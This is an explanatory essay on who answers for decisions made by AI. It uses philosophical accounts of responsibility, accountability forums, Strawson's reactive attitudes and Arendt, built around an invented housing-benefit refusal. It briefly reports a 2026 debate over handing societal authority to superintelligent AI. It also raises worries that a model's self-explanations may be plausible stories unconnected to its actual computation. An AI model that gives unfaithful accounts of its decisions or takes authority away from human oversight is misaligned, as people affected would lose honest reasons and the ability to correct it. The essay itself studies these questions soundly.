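# Who answers for decisions made by AI: responsibility, accountability and trust as relations between people

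## What does it mean to answer for a decision?

Responsibility for automated decisions is a subject in philosophy, law and public administration. It concerns what people owe one another when a computer system produces a decision that affects someone's life: who has to explain the decision, who deserves blame if it was wrong, and who has to repair the damage. Writers on the subject often start from a typed page, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course. It reads, in large capitals, "a computer can never be held accountable", and gives this as the reason a computer must never make a management decision.

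Nobody has managed to trace the page to its source. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, collected what people remember of it. A Twitter user seems to have been the first to post a photograph of it, in February 2017, and later said that the page came from internal training in 1979. By one account, it had turned up among the work papers of someone's father. IBM's archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it, but this proves little because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. A flood destroyed the original in 2019, so the only evidence for the date is the poster's word. IBM uses the line anyway. In *AI decision-making*, an article on the company's website, Bonderud opens with the quotation, attributes it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", and then asks whether companies still need a human in the loop.

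The page is circulating again because computers now do much of what its writer wanted to forbid. Another IBM article, Slocum's *The accountability gap in autonomous AI* (2026), describes AI agents (systems that act as well as produce text) that already execute trades and modify infrastructure, often with little human intervention. Medsker and Virmani (2026) think the central question has moved from whether such systems are ready for consequential decisions to who is accountable when they get one wrong. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 72% agreed or strongly agreed that it will.

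Masley, who has seen people share the slogan in arguments about driverless cars and about chatbots that encourage users' delusions, thinks it is basically wrong. *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* points out that a company can watch a machine around the clock, rewrite it, or withdraw every copy at once, none of which it could do to an employee. Masley sees social punishment as only a clumsy way to improve behaviour. Trystan Goetze, in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, defends the slogan with the example of a loan. An applicant whom a human adviser turns down can ask why and, if the reasons are weak, go to a supervisor or a regulator. A computer accepts only the inputs its makers designed it to accept, and blaming it achieves nothing. Masley and Goetze could both be right, because Masley uses "accountable" to mean open to correction, while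 Goetze uses it to mean having to give reasons to somebody who may reject them.

### The senses of responsibility

An invented case helps to keep the meanings apart. Ana applies to her city for housing benefit. An AI system from a vendor assesses her application and returns a refusal. A caseworker sees the result and clicks "confirm", and the city sends Ana a letter. The head of the housing department had approved the system a year earlier. The refusal was a mistake, because the system counted a lump sum of overdue wages as Ana's monthly income. Real cases resemble this one. Cofone writes in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm for most of the 2010s to flag possible fraud in claims for childcare benefits.

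Who is responsible for Ana's refusal? "Responsible" has several senses, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four in his 1967 essay "Varieties of Responsibility". He told the story of a sea captain who was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Karin Boxer analyses the story in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*.

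To be causally responsible for an outcome is to have brought it about or helped to. A storm can be responsible for a shipwreck in this sense, and the AI system, the lump payment, the caseworker's click and the department head's approval can all be responsible for Ana's refusal. Hart noticed that the tense of the verb often shows which sense of "responsible" is meant. Saying that a living person *was* responsible for a loss is a claim about causes, while saying that she *is* responsible for it is a claim about blame or liability.

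Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a position. The caseworker has to check claims, the department head has to see that the office's tools are fit for their purpose, and the vendor has whatever duties its contract lists. For Hart, the position need not be a formal post. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a responsibility. He doubted that very brief and simple duties, such as a soldier's duty to pick up a piece of litter on command, deserve the name, though Boxer sees no great harm in using it for them too. If the caseworker's job is to examine each claim, then Ana's claim was the caseworker's responsibility. If the job has shrunk to clicking "confirm" on whatever appears, the caseworker may have little role responsibility left by Hart's test. Hart's other two senses are liability, discussed below,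 and capacity, as when the captain's doctors found him sane and so responsible for his actions.

Within moral responsibility, the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished attributability, which an act has when it expresses a person's own values or judgment, from accountability, which means being open to other people's demands and to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces interest in the distinction to a debate between Watson and Susan Wolf over "real self" theories. On those theories, a person under hypnosis is not responsible because her actions are cut off from her values. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) gives an example of attributability without full accountability, in which a person whose moral faculties have been blunted by years of psychological trauma commits a crime. The act is the person's own and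 the intentions behind it were bad, yet full blame would be unfair.

In Ana's case, attributability depends on what the caseworker did. A caseworker who read the file and concluded that Ana earned too much made a judgment about her, and the refusal expresses that judgment. One who clicked without reading the file made a different choice, which shows a willingness to pass on the system's results. The department head, who had never heard of Ana, chose to adopt the system.

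Answerability concerns the questions that others can properly ask a person. T. M. Scanlon tied moral responsibility to judgments that others can ask a person to defend. Angela Smith developed this idea, arguing that answerability is the basic form of moral responsibility. David Shoemaker disagrees with both and holds that attributability, answerability and accountability are distinct. Different people can be asked different questions. Ana can ask the caseworker why nobody looked at her payslips, and the department head why the city bought a system that confuses arrears with salary. Antony Duff, in *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, separates answerability from liability and adds that whoever demands an answer must be ready to listen to it. If the department head commissioned sensible tests and the vendor concealed the results, the department head would still have to answer for the purchase,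 but might owe nothing after doing so.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or to undergo punishment. The courts in Hart's story found the captain criminally responsible for his negligence and, in separate proceedings, responsible for the loss of life and property. Someone can also be liable without being at fault. Goetze recalls that Helen Nissenbaum proposed in the 1990s to hold software developers strictly liable for their products, as the law can hold makers of hazardous materials liable even when they have technically done nothing wrong. Similarly, a city might have to pay Ana her arrears even if every official had behaved well.

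### Accountability before a forum

Watson's accountability is part of the morality of blame. Writers on government use the word for something more institutional, and the definition they cite most comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union, he calls accountability "a specific social relation" between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify their conduct. The forum can question the actor and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist.

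The definition is deliberately narrow. Bovens complains that "accountability" has become "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and a narrow definition lets a researcher check whether the relation exists in a given case. Transparency alone is not accountability. If the city published a full description of its AI system online, that would help a forum do its work, but a description addressed to the general public would not oblige anyone to reply. Consulting residents before the purchase would not count either, since accountability in this sense concerns past conduct. Bovens also requires that consequences be possible, even if none follow, because this possibility distinguishes being called to account from volunteering information.

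Scholars usually divide the relation into three steps, as Yannis Papadopoulos (2023) explains in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*. *A matter of information, discussion and consequences*, a study of EU interest groups by Fraussen, Albareda and colleagues (2021), uses a common set of names for the steps in its title. If Ana appeals to a tribunal, the city is the actor and the tribunal is the forum.

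In the information phase, the city has to tell the tribunal what it did and why, but it may be unable to. The letter to Ana may contain only the words "criteria not met", and the caseworker may know nothing more. The vendor may refuse to share information on grounds of commercial secrecy, which Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, expects to limit what designers will reveal. A vendor that cooperates fully may still have no intelligible reason to give, because its model learned from data and even specialists cannot explain its results.

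Discussion begins when the tribunal or Ana asks questions, such as why the city treated one payment as a monthly wage. Someone who can reply and take in new information has to be present. A city lawyer who reads out the model's accuracy figures supplies information but doesn't answer any question about Ana. The online form can't take in her explanation if it has no field for "this was back pay". Goetze describes the same difficulty for a student who applies for a loan through a system with no question about student status.

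The consequences might be a reversed decision, back payment, a reprimand, or a cancelled contract with the vendor. Formal penalties are not essential. An ombudsman who can only recommend may get good results, but the phase fails if nobody with power over the city acts on the recommendation. It also fails, less visibly, if the tribunal pays Ana but the system keeps misreading lump payments for everyone who does not appeal. Bovens values accountability partly because officials who expect judgment adjust their conduct beforehand, but a city has no incentive to do so if occasional appeals cost it less than repairing the system.

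The tribunal also has to settle who appears as the actor. Bovens lists four ways in which forums deal with organisations where many people have shaped a result:

- *Corporate.* The city answers as a legal body, and the tribunal need not work out which official did what.
- *Hierarchical.* The department head answers to the outside world for everything below, and deals with the caseworker internally.
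- *Collective.* Any member of the department may have to answer for the whole. Bovens finds this hard to square with modern ideas of guilt, except in small bodies such as cabinets.
- *Individual.* Each official answers for his or her own contribution. Bovens thinks this the fairest way when it comes to sanctions.

The vendor fits awkwardly into the list, since it lies outside the organisation and may owe an account to the city alone.

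A city can also be accountable to one forum and not to another. Lechterman cites Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane's finding that the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The housing department could report to the city council every quarter on costs and error rates, answer every question the council asks, and still owe Ana nothing she could enforce. Its defenders and critics would then both have a point, but they would probably be talking about accountability to different people.

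### Social facts and computational facts

Debts, promises and public offices are social facts, which exist because people recognise and uphold them. If Ana owes a friend twenty euros, the debt consists in what the two of them, and the people around them, treat as owed. Nobody could discover it by inspecting the banknotes, and it persists while they sleep. A mayor holds office because people treat an election as conferring it, and the office survives a change of mayor. Social facts don't depend on one person's opinion, so Ana cannot cancel her debt by deciding that she has none.

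A computational fact is a fact about what a system computed or recorded, such as the model's score of 0.31 for Ana's application, or a logged click on "confirm" from a certain user account at 10:42. Anyone with access to the machine can check such facts, and they would be true even if nobody cared about them. They can change independently of facts about people's duties. If the city council resolves that from Monday the department head must explain every automated refusal in person, Ana gains someone to question, but no score changes. If the vendor updates the model instead, thousands of scores may change while everybody's duties stay the same.

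Computational facts still matter as evidence. Slocum lists questions that a company should be able to answer about its AI agents, including who authorised a transaction and exactly what the agent was configured to do. A configuration file can establish the agent's setup. A log can show whose credentials the system accepted for the transaction, but the company's rules and the law determine whether that person had the authority to approve it.

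Johnson applies this way of thinking to accountability itself. She accepts most of Bovens's definition but prefers to call accountability a practice, which rests on shared beliefs and norms that people often don't notice until someone breaks them. When Volkswagen's emissions fraud came to light, regulators, customers and the company itself all assumed that the company had to explain. In other cases, people do not yet share that belief. Johnson imagines residents who demand to know what chemicals a factory releases into their water, and a company that refuses because no law requires it to tell them. On a strict reading of Bovens, there would be no accountability here. Johnson rejects this reading because it would make it impossible for anyone to defy accountability. She sees such demands as one way new obligations form, and she thinks accountability for algorithms is at this stage. If Ana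 writes to the vendor and the vendor replies that it answers only to the city, they may be disagreeing about an obligation that is still forming.

It is less clear how far the moral senses of responsibility are also social facts. R. Jay Wallace, who followed P. F. Strawson in starting from resentment and gratitude, holds that facts about responsibility are "somehow dependent on our practices of holding people responsible" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza worried that such views could place a community's practices beyond criticism merely because they are its practices. Causal responsibility does not depend on recognition, and it is the one relation in Ana's case that plainly includes the machine. We still need to settle which of the other relations can hold when a machine has produced the decision, and with whom.

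## Why would a decision need a person who answers for it?

Many writers on AI think that only people, or institutions that people run, can answer for a decision like Ana's refusal. They seldom set out the steps, and some steps are a good deal stronger than others. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To answer for a decision is to stand in a relation to other people, who may demand reasons and respond to them.
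2. Having that standing takes being open to address, having something at stake, and being able to apologise, make amends and bind oneself for the future.
3. No description of a computation settles whether something has that standing.
4. Present AI systems lack it.
5. So either persons answer for a decision or nobody does.

"Persons" includes organisations here. A city can receive a complaint, pay compensation and commit to a change, but only because people act in its name.

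*Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (Rigley, 2022) summarises the philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs's version of premise 1. He thinks a responsible person owes others a justification, much as a suspect has to produce an alibi, and that praise, blame and liability all rest on that justification.

Premise 2 combines several requirements. The caseworker can understand Ana's question about her payslips as a question about the caseworker's own actions. An apology also concerns the future. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson wrote that a wrongdoer who asks for forgiveness admits that the other person could properly resent the attitude behind the act, and disowns that attitude for the future. A department head who apologises to Ana but leaves the system running as before has done only the first of these.

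The most doubtful requirement is having something at stake. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026), a paper on the pace of AI development, defines an organisation as having control only if someone there can notice that things are going badly wrong, object, halt the system and undo what it decided, and has "something to lose by not doing so". McKee wants a named person on every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. Requiring a stake makes sense for someone whose job is to prevent harm, since a supervisor who loses nothing by approving everything will probably approve everything. It is less obvious that someone needs a stake to answer for a decision afterwards. A department head who has retired on a full pension and has nothing to lose still owes Ana an explanation. Perhaps a stake makes people answer well but isn't part of what answering is.

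Premise 3 is easy to accept, but it is as true of brains as of chips. A complete trace of the vendor's model would show how a lump sum turned into a monthly income, but not who owes Ana an explanation. A complete scan of the caseworker's brain would not show that either, because nothing in those neurons makes the caseworker an employee of the city. The difference between people and machines therefore has to come from premise 4.

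Premise 4 used to look easier to defend. Heinrichs thought that a machine, asked why it did something, could at best supply the causal history of its output. A current language model will write Ana a courteous justification with moral reasons and an apology, and may write it better than a tired caseworker would. A commenter on Masley's essay worries that such an account is only a plausible story with no connection to the computation, whereas a human driver's memory, though partly reconstructed, goes back to thinking that did occur. Even if the account is accurate, the system can't repay Ana unless the city gives it access to money, and its assurance that the mistake won't happen again doesn't bind the version that the vendor installs next month. These limits come from how people have set the system up, and some of them could change, so premise 4 covers only present systems. Rigley suspects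 that Heinrichs dismisses future machines too quickly.

Premises 3 and 4 are also in some tension. If facts about computation had no bearing on standing, nobody could show that an AI system lacks standing by pointing to how the system works. We can resolve this by reading "settles" strictly. Facts about a system may count against its standing, or even rule it out, but no such fact is enough to confer it.

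The five steps leave open the possibility that nobody answers for the decision. The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought that modern bureaucracy tended towards this. To show that the city must provide someone who answers, the argument also needs a reason why Ana has a claim to an answer.

### Social facts without persons

The claim that responsibility is a social fact doesn't imply that only persons can bear it, or vice versa, though people often confuse the two claims. Paper can be money and a river can be a national border because people treat them that way, and neither is a person. If responsibility existed purely through recognition, a community could in principle start to recognise the city's AI system as responsible, though whether it could succeed is a separate question. Conversely, someone who thinks that responsibility requires free will, and that only persons have free will,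 will restrict responsibility to persons whatever any community believes.

Connecting the two claims takes a further premise about what someone or something must do to have a particular social status. A banknote doesn't have to do anything to be money, but a debtor has to pay. Some monarchies have crowned infants. The infant really was king, because people recognised him as king, but their recognition didn't make him able to answer for a decree, so a regent governed and answered questions in his place.

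Premise 2 serves this purpose in the argument. If answering for something includes giving reasons and making amends, only something that can do both qualifies, and at the moment only persons can. Anyone who wants to restrict responsibility to persons therefore has to defend a view about the abilities responsibility requires, because its social character alone doesn't justify the restriction.

### Strawson and the order of explanation

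Philosophers disagree about whether people count as responsible because others hold them responsible, or whether others hold them responsible because of abilities they have. The modern dispute goes back to Strawson's lecture, whose official subject was determinism, the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens. Strawson described "pessimists", who think that blame would be unjustified if determinism were true, and "optimists", who reply that blame and punishment would still be justified because they regulate behaviour in socially desirable ways.

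Strawson thought both camps had overlooked what it is like to deal with other people. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but you will resent it only if they acted out of contempt. Philosophers now call resentment, gratitude and similar responses the reactive attitudes. These attitudes are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show, and they reflect a demand for a certain degree of regard. Strawson also included indignation on behalf of third parties and the guilt people feel when they themselves fail to meet that demand.

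We can stop resenting someone for two kinds of reason. The first is an excuse, such as "She didn't know" or "he was pushed", which changes how we see the injury, though we can still demand regard from the person who caused it. It would be an excuse if the caseworker never received Ana's payslips. The second kind, such as "He's only a child" or the discovery that someone is delusional, changes how we see the person. We then tend towards what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we see the other person as someone to manage, treat or train. He wrote that we can fight or negotiate with such a person, but not quarrel or reason with them. The attitude can still include pity and some kinds of love. People can also adopt it towards ordinary adults for a while, to help with policy or to escape the strain of being involved. Strawson didn't believe that anyone could keep it up towards everybody,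 or that believing in determinism would make them try.

Engineers already take the objective attitude to Ana's AI system. They look for the fault and repair it, and nobody finds this strange. If the city treated the caseworker the same way, adjusting the training course without ever asking what the caseworker had been thinking, most people would think something was missing.

Philosophers disagree about what explains the difference. On a practice-first reading of Strawson, to be responsible is just to be a proper target of these attitudes, and no deeper fact underlies this. He did write that the framework as a whole "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification", and he compared it to learning from experience, which nobody chose to begin and which reflection can refine only from within. A capacity-first philosopher will ask why children and people with severe delusions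 fall outside the framework, if not because they lack some ability. An Open University course text tentatively suggests that the attitudes fit beings with a capacity for free choice, but notes that asking what that capacity is could bring back the debate Strawson wanted to leave behind.

In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), Pamela Hieronymi doubts both of the usual accounts of why Strawson thought the framework of reactive attitudes, such as resentment, was safe. The psychological account is that people just can't give up these attitudes. The conceptual account is that nobody can support or attack a whole practice with notions that the practice itself creates. Neither account would lead a reader to expect Strawson to accuse his opponent of a kind of contradiction, as he does twice in the text. The difference has some bearing on AI, because people's inability to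 stop resenting one another wouldn't help us decide whether to start resenting machines. Strawson did allow endless room for criticism and change within the framework, and a proposal to admit machines might count as such a change.

Later philosophers have worked out the alternatives, and premise 3 fares differently under each.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who worried about placing a community's practices beyond criticism, emphasised capacity. In their theory, people are responsible for an act when it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. It must involve recognising a suitable range of reasons, some of them moral, and must be able to lead to a different act when there is good reason for one. David Brink and Dana Nelkin require that people be able to recognise reasons and act on them, and that circumstances give them a fair opportunity to avoid doing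 wrong.

These theories challenge premise 3 most strongly. Responsiveness to reasons depends at least partly on what would happen if the inputs were different, and engineers can test that. They can give the system Ana's file, then give it the same file with a note that the payment was arrears, and see whether the result changes. If the capacity were nothing more than such a pattern, a description of the computation could do much to settle who or what is responsible. Fischer and Ravizza can partly resist this conclusion, because they also require people to have come to see themselves as fair targets of the reactive attitudes. It is unclear what would count as meeting that condition in a machine.

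R. Jay Wallace takes a position between the two sides. He argues that people are responsible when it would be fair to hold them responsible, and that this is fair only if they can grasp moral reasons and guide their conduct by them. Tests of an AI system might reveal something about those abilities, but they cannot settle whether holding it responsible would be fair, because that is a moral question. Premise 3 therefore still holds, though facts about the machine now matter to it.

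David Shoemaker compares the blameworthy with the funny. Funny things may have nothing in common except that they merit amusement from beings with a human sense of humour, and certain acts are similarly blameworthy because they merit anger. On this view, no list of computational features could pick out the responsible agents without reference to human responses, so premise 3 is quite secure. Premise 4 becomes harder to prove, because its defenders have to explain why a machine doesn't merit anger. Whether people feel anger at machines doesn't settle this, since people can get angry at a printer without the printer meriting it.

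On a cruder practice-first view, a community's customs alone make it so. Premise 3 would then be true without further argument, and premise 4 would only describe current custom.

These philosophers can all accept that having a capacity is different from owing an answer. A judge in another country may have every ability that Fischer, Ravizza, Brink and Nelkin might require and still owe Ana no answer, because the judge has no connection with her case. Premise 3 is easiest to defend as a claim about that connection. Even a machine with all the right capacities would not owe Ana an answer merely because it had them.

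### Reasons have an addressee

The usual theories of responsibility concentrate on the person who acts. On these theories, a person is responsible only if they had control and knew what they were doing, two conditions that go back to Aristotle. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) adds the person to whom the agent is responsible, in this case Ana, and calls that person the responsibility patient.

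Coeckelbergh begins with knowledge. Aristotle's list of the things people can be ignorant of includes the instrument they are using. An official who relies on a system with no idea how it reaches its results is ignorant in this way, and to that extent doesn't know what they are doing. An official who can't explain a refusal has acted without enough knowledge and has also failed Ana, who may rightly ask why. If she can't ask, someone else may ask on her behalf.

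This affects what counts as a good explanation. Coeckelbergh sees explainability primarily as something people do for other people, whereas engineers often treat it as a property of a model that better technical tools can improve. He considers those tools useful insofar as they help people explain decisions to each other. He doesn't ask for a full causal history, which people rarely give or expect in ordinary life. "We counted your back pay as monthly income" would serve Ana better than a table of the model's weights. The official has to choose what is relevant to her, by imagining what she wants to know or by asking her. In some settings, such as high-frequency trading, the machine acts so fast that anyone who asks "why?" is always too late. Coeckelbergh thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation there.

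He assumes that AI can't be responsible, and leaves aside whether this is a deep truth or a social convention. His paper is therefore not evidence for premise 4, but it does close the gap after premise 5. If Ana has a claim to reasons, then an arrangement in which nobody answers leaves that claim unmet, and whoever set it up has wronged her.

An official who had no part in a decision might still satisfy a claim to reasons by explaining it well. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, asks for more when the stakes are high. Her examples are a judge who passes sentence, a doctor who decides on treatment, and citizens who decide together about their society. People in these roles have particular duties to the people they decide about. Even if an AI system always reached the same conclusions as human experts, nobody would have taken on the judgment as their own while aware of what it meant for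 the person's life. Susienka calls taking on a judgment in this way bearing the moral weight. Without it, the person does not receive what the philosopher Stephen Darwall named recognition respect, which people deserve simply as moral agents.

Susienka denies that AI agents can do this. They pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but in her view they lack self-consciousness, emotion and the human vulnerability that can give rise to compassion. She argues this philosophically and doesn't test current systems. She also argues that even a machine that could bear the weight would lack the obligations people have to one another, so the question of whether to pass the weight to it would remain.

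She also makes an argument from statistics, which seems weaker. An AI system, she writes, judges a person by data about other people who are similar in a few respects, and the person deserves a judgment about their own case. But a caseworker who applies an income limit also treats Ana as one of a class, and a system that reads Ana's whole file may take in more of her circumstances than a caseworker who has ten minutes. The main argument doesn't depend on this one, because it concerns whether anyone takes responsibility for applying a result to Ana, wherever the result came from.

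Susienka thinks that people who hand their decisions to a system also lose something, which is the chance to question the rules they apply. A judge who must apply a harsh law to the person in front of them has occasion to wonder whether the law is right. A caseworker who had to refuse one family after another over back pay might begin to object to the rule. A system that perfectly reproduced the caseworker's decisions would keep refusing families even after the caseworker would have started objecting.

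Adding a human signature would not necessarily help, since a caseworker who clicks "confirm" without reading does not bear the weight of the decision. Susienka accepts that some people may prefer an AI decision, for instance if human officials have been biased against them, and she would not stop them. She cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and suspects that mistrust between people partly explains this. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in some grave cases, and that the public should work out the limits of that right. If people may turn down the human decider, her argument gives them a claim that they can use or waive. It doesn't show that every decision must have a human author, and it has little to do with routine decisions such as the price of a bus ticket.

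### Is it enough to correct the machine?

Andy Masley objects that accountability is only a means to better behaviour, and that computers are easier to correct than people. He asks his readers to imagine treating employees as companies treat software. A manager has Bill killed because a replacement would be half a second faster at each task. Martha keeps getting a subject wrong, so someone operates on her brain. An employee named Andy runs over a squirrel, and his employer reviews footage from the cameras that surround his car day and night, then keeps him off the road until surgeons have altered him. Treating people this way would be monstrous, but companies do the equivalent to computers all the time, which is why Masley thinks we hold computers to a much higher standard.

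When a driverless Waymo taxi ran over a cat in San Francisco, people shared the IBM slogan widely. Masley estimates that human drivers would probably have run over 75 to 150 times as many animals in the same distance. Many of them would have driven off before anybody saw a number plate, while a Waymo car carries the company's brand, and even mild bad publicity costs the company money. In Florida, he adds, someone who kills a person while driving drunk can eventually drive again if it was a first offence. Similarly, he says, anonymous users feed one another's delusions online and rarely suffer for it, while a single new case involving a chatbot can bring a company like OpenAI widespread condemnation. Masley agrees that nobody should use computers to dodge accountability, but thinks it is hard to dodge it this way.

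A commenter on the essay goes further, arguing that since training already changes an AI system's bad behaviour, the only reason to ask for more would be a belief in punishment for its own sake, and that taking revenge on something that isn't conscious makes no sense.

But Ana doesn't have to want revenge. Suppose the vendor repairs the fault overnight, and the system never again mistakes arrears for a salary. Future applicants are better off, but Ana still has no money, no explanation, and no acknowledgement that the city got her case wrong. If the fault could never recur and Ana was never going to complain, a purely forward-looking view would give the city little reason to write to her, unless it counted an answer to her as good in itself, which would concede most of the point. Strawson's pessimist objects that the usefulness of blame is "not even the right sort of basis" for it, and Strawson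 later agrees that speaking only of social utility leaves out something vital. Masley's remedies are what the objective attitude recommends, and they suit a machine very well, but they are not a way of answering a person.

Someone also has to decide to correct the system. Cameras and logs may reveal a fault, but the vendor can leave it if the repair costs too much, and a city that wants to save money may not regard wrongful refusals as a fault. In Masley's own example, publicity puts pressure on Waymo, the company, not on the car. Strawson made a similar point about the proposal to treat all offenders as objects of policy. He asked to whom anyone could address such a recommendation, and answered that it could only be the powerful, the authorities. Only the vendor, and perhaps the city, has the power to rewrite Ana's system, so she needs a way to make them use it.

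Much of the objection still holds. Where the main concern is to prevent injuries, close monitoring and quick repair may do more than blaming one driver after another. Anyone who insisted on answerable human drivers even if many more people died would need a very strong reason. Masley is also right that human answerability often fails in practice, as it does when a driver flees. And an apology is worth little if the fault isn't fixed. Strawson himself granted that people believe to some extent that blame and punishment are useful, and McGeer (2014) reads his defence of responsibility as "avowedly consequentialist", alongside its appeals to human nature and everyday practice. If she is right, usefulness is part of what justifies holding people to account, so defenders of the practice can call Masley's evidence incomplete but not irrelevant.

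In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly over a larger version of the same question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view reason much as Masley does, and also argue that people should drive far less once driverless cars are demonstrably safer. Alexandr Wang of Meta replied that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

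Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected Axios's account of his views on the day it appeared, and Axios stood by it. Mills noted in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that Amodei had earlier spoken of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also of many cases in which people would want to stay in charge even if they decided worse. That preference can't come from a concern for better outcomes alone. In his reply, which Mills also covered, Amodei said that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gave human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

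Amodei opposes AI that governs society but often favours AI that completes a particular task from start to finish. Ana's refusal fits both descriptions, because assessing a housing benefit claim is a task that a system can complete by itself and also an exercise of public power over the claimant.

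## What did Hannah Arendt say about owning a deed?

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) was a German-Jewish political theorist who fled Germany in 1933 and later settled in the United States. Two of her works bear most directly on who answers for a decision. *The Human Condition* (1958) explains what it means to act among other people. *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1964 essay reprinted in the Montréal Review in 2023, is about people who did terrible things as parts of a bureaucracy. "Owning" a deed is shorthand for what she describes. But she also held that nobody is the author of the story their deeds produce, which seems to leave little to own.

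### Labour, work and action

Ana's refusal looked like both a routine task and an exercise of power over her. Arendt distinguishes three kinds of activity, and the refusal has features of more than one. Labour serves the needs of the body, and people have to repeat it every day. Work produces things, such as tables and houses, that together make up an artificial world that should outlast its makers. Action is what people do directly with one another, by word and deed. A carpenter starts with a model of the table in mind and can judge the result by it, but people who act have no such model because the outcome depends on what others do.

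Arendt thinks action requires plurality, the fact that "men, not Man, live on the earth". People are similar enough to understand one another, but they differ enough that they have to make themselves understood. If they were identical, predictable copies, action would be an unnecessary luxury, and a few signs would be enough to communicate their identical wants. Action also requires what she calls natality, the capacity to begin something new, which people have because each of them came into the world as a newcomer. To act is to start something that nobody could have derived from what came before.

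Assessing a benefit claim resembles work, since the official applies a known standard to reach a correct result. But the refusal also affects Ana, who can respond by appealing, moving to another city or organising other claimants. Arendt might still have hesitated to call the refusal action. She mostly kept the term for politics, and she distrusted "the social", her name for the organisation of society into predictable processes. Lisa Herzog, in *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), reads her more generously and finds openings for action wherever people can meet as equals and change course together, including in the workplace. Applying Arendt to a housing office requires something like Herzog's reading.

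### The "who" in a deed

In the book's section on speech and action, Arendt separates *what* somebody is from *who* somebody is. What people are consists of qualities, talents and shortcomings, which others may share, while who they are shows in what they say and do. A personnel file might tell Ana what the caseworker is, but she would learn something about who the caseworker is by hearing how they dealt with her claim.

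Other people see this "who" more clearly than the person does. Arendt compares it to the *daimon* of Greek religion, a spirit that looks over someone's shoulder all their life and is visible only to those they meet. People therefore can't choose who they reveal themselves to be when they act, though they have to be willing to risk revealing themselves. Criminals in hiding and people who do good works in secret avoid that risk.

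Speech matters here because doers identify themselves through it, by telling others what they are doing, what they have done and what they intend. Without speech, Arendt writes, there would be no actors, only "performing robots" whose achievements would be incomprehensible in human terms. She was writing about people, decades before a machine could compose a letter in the first person. A language model can now add "I have considered your application" to a refusal, but on her account those words don't identify a doer. She also ties action so closely to birth that her account has no obvious place for machines, though someone who thinks machines can begin something new might try to extend it to them.

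She writes that "Action without a name, a 'who' attached to it, is meaningless". Unlike a work of art, a deed loses its relevance if nobody knows whose it is. Her example is the monuments to the Unknown Soldier built after the First World War. She thought that four years of slaughter ought to have revealed somebody, and that people built the monuments because they could not accept that the agent of the war had been nobody. In her view, the war had robbed the unknown dead of their human dignity, though not of their achievement.

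A deed that is meaningless in this sense can still do harm. A refusal that nobody claims as their own costs Ana as much rent as any other. Arendt's claim is about how people can understand an event, and it doesn't prove that Ana has a right to an answer. Coeckelbergh's argument about the person to whom reasons are due supports that conclusion better. Arendt's claim does give a reason to think that even a perfect explanation of the system's output would be incomplete if it didn't tell Ana who had refused her.

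### Forgiving and promising

A carpenter can take apart a table he dislikes, but a deed is harder to take back because it affects people who respond with deeds of their own. This is why Arendt calls the consequences of action boundless. They are also unpredictable, because the meaning of an act depends on the story that follows, and nobody can see the whole story until it is over. Better calculation would not help. Arendt remarks that an electronic computer could foretell the future if the only problem were that people can't work out all the logical consequences of an act.

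People therefore have to live with having done things whose results they could not have known. In a passage that Plough reprinted as *The Faculty of Forgiving* (2023), Arendt names forgiving as the remedy for irreversibility and promising as the remedy for unpredictability. Forgiving releases people from the consequences of what they did. Without it, she thinks, one deed could trap a person for good, like the sorcerer's apprentice who doesn't know the formula to break the spell. Promises create "islands of security" in an uncertain future. They also give people a stable identity, because others can confirm that the person who promised is the one who must now deliver.

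Both remedies need other people. Arendt argues that nobody can feel bound by a promise made only to themselves, and that nobody can forgive themselves. She explains the second claim in *On forgiveness*, a longer extract from the same pages. People forgive what someone did for the sake of who did it, and this "who" appears only to others. They don't have to love or even admire the wrongdoer. Respect is enough, by which Arendt means a regard for the person that doesn't depend on their qualities or achievements.

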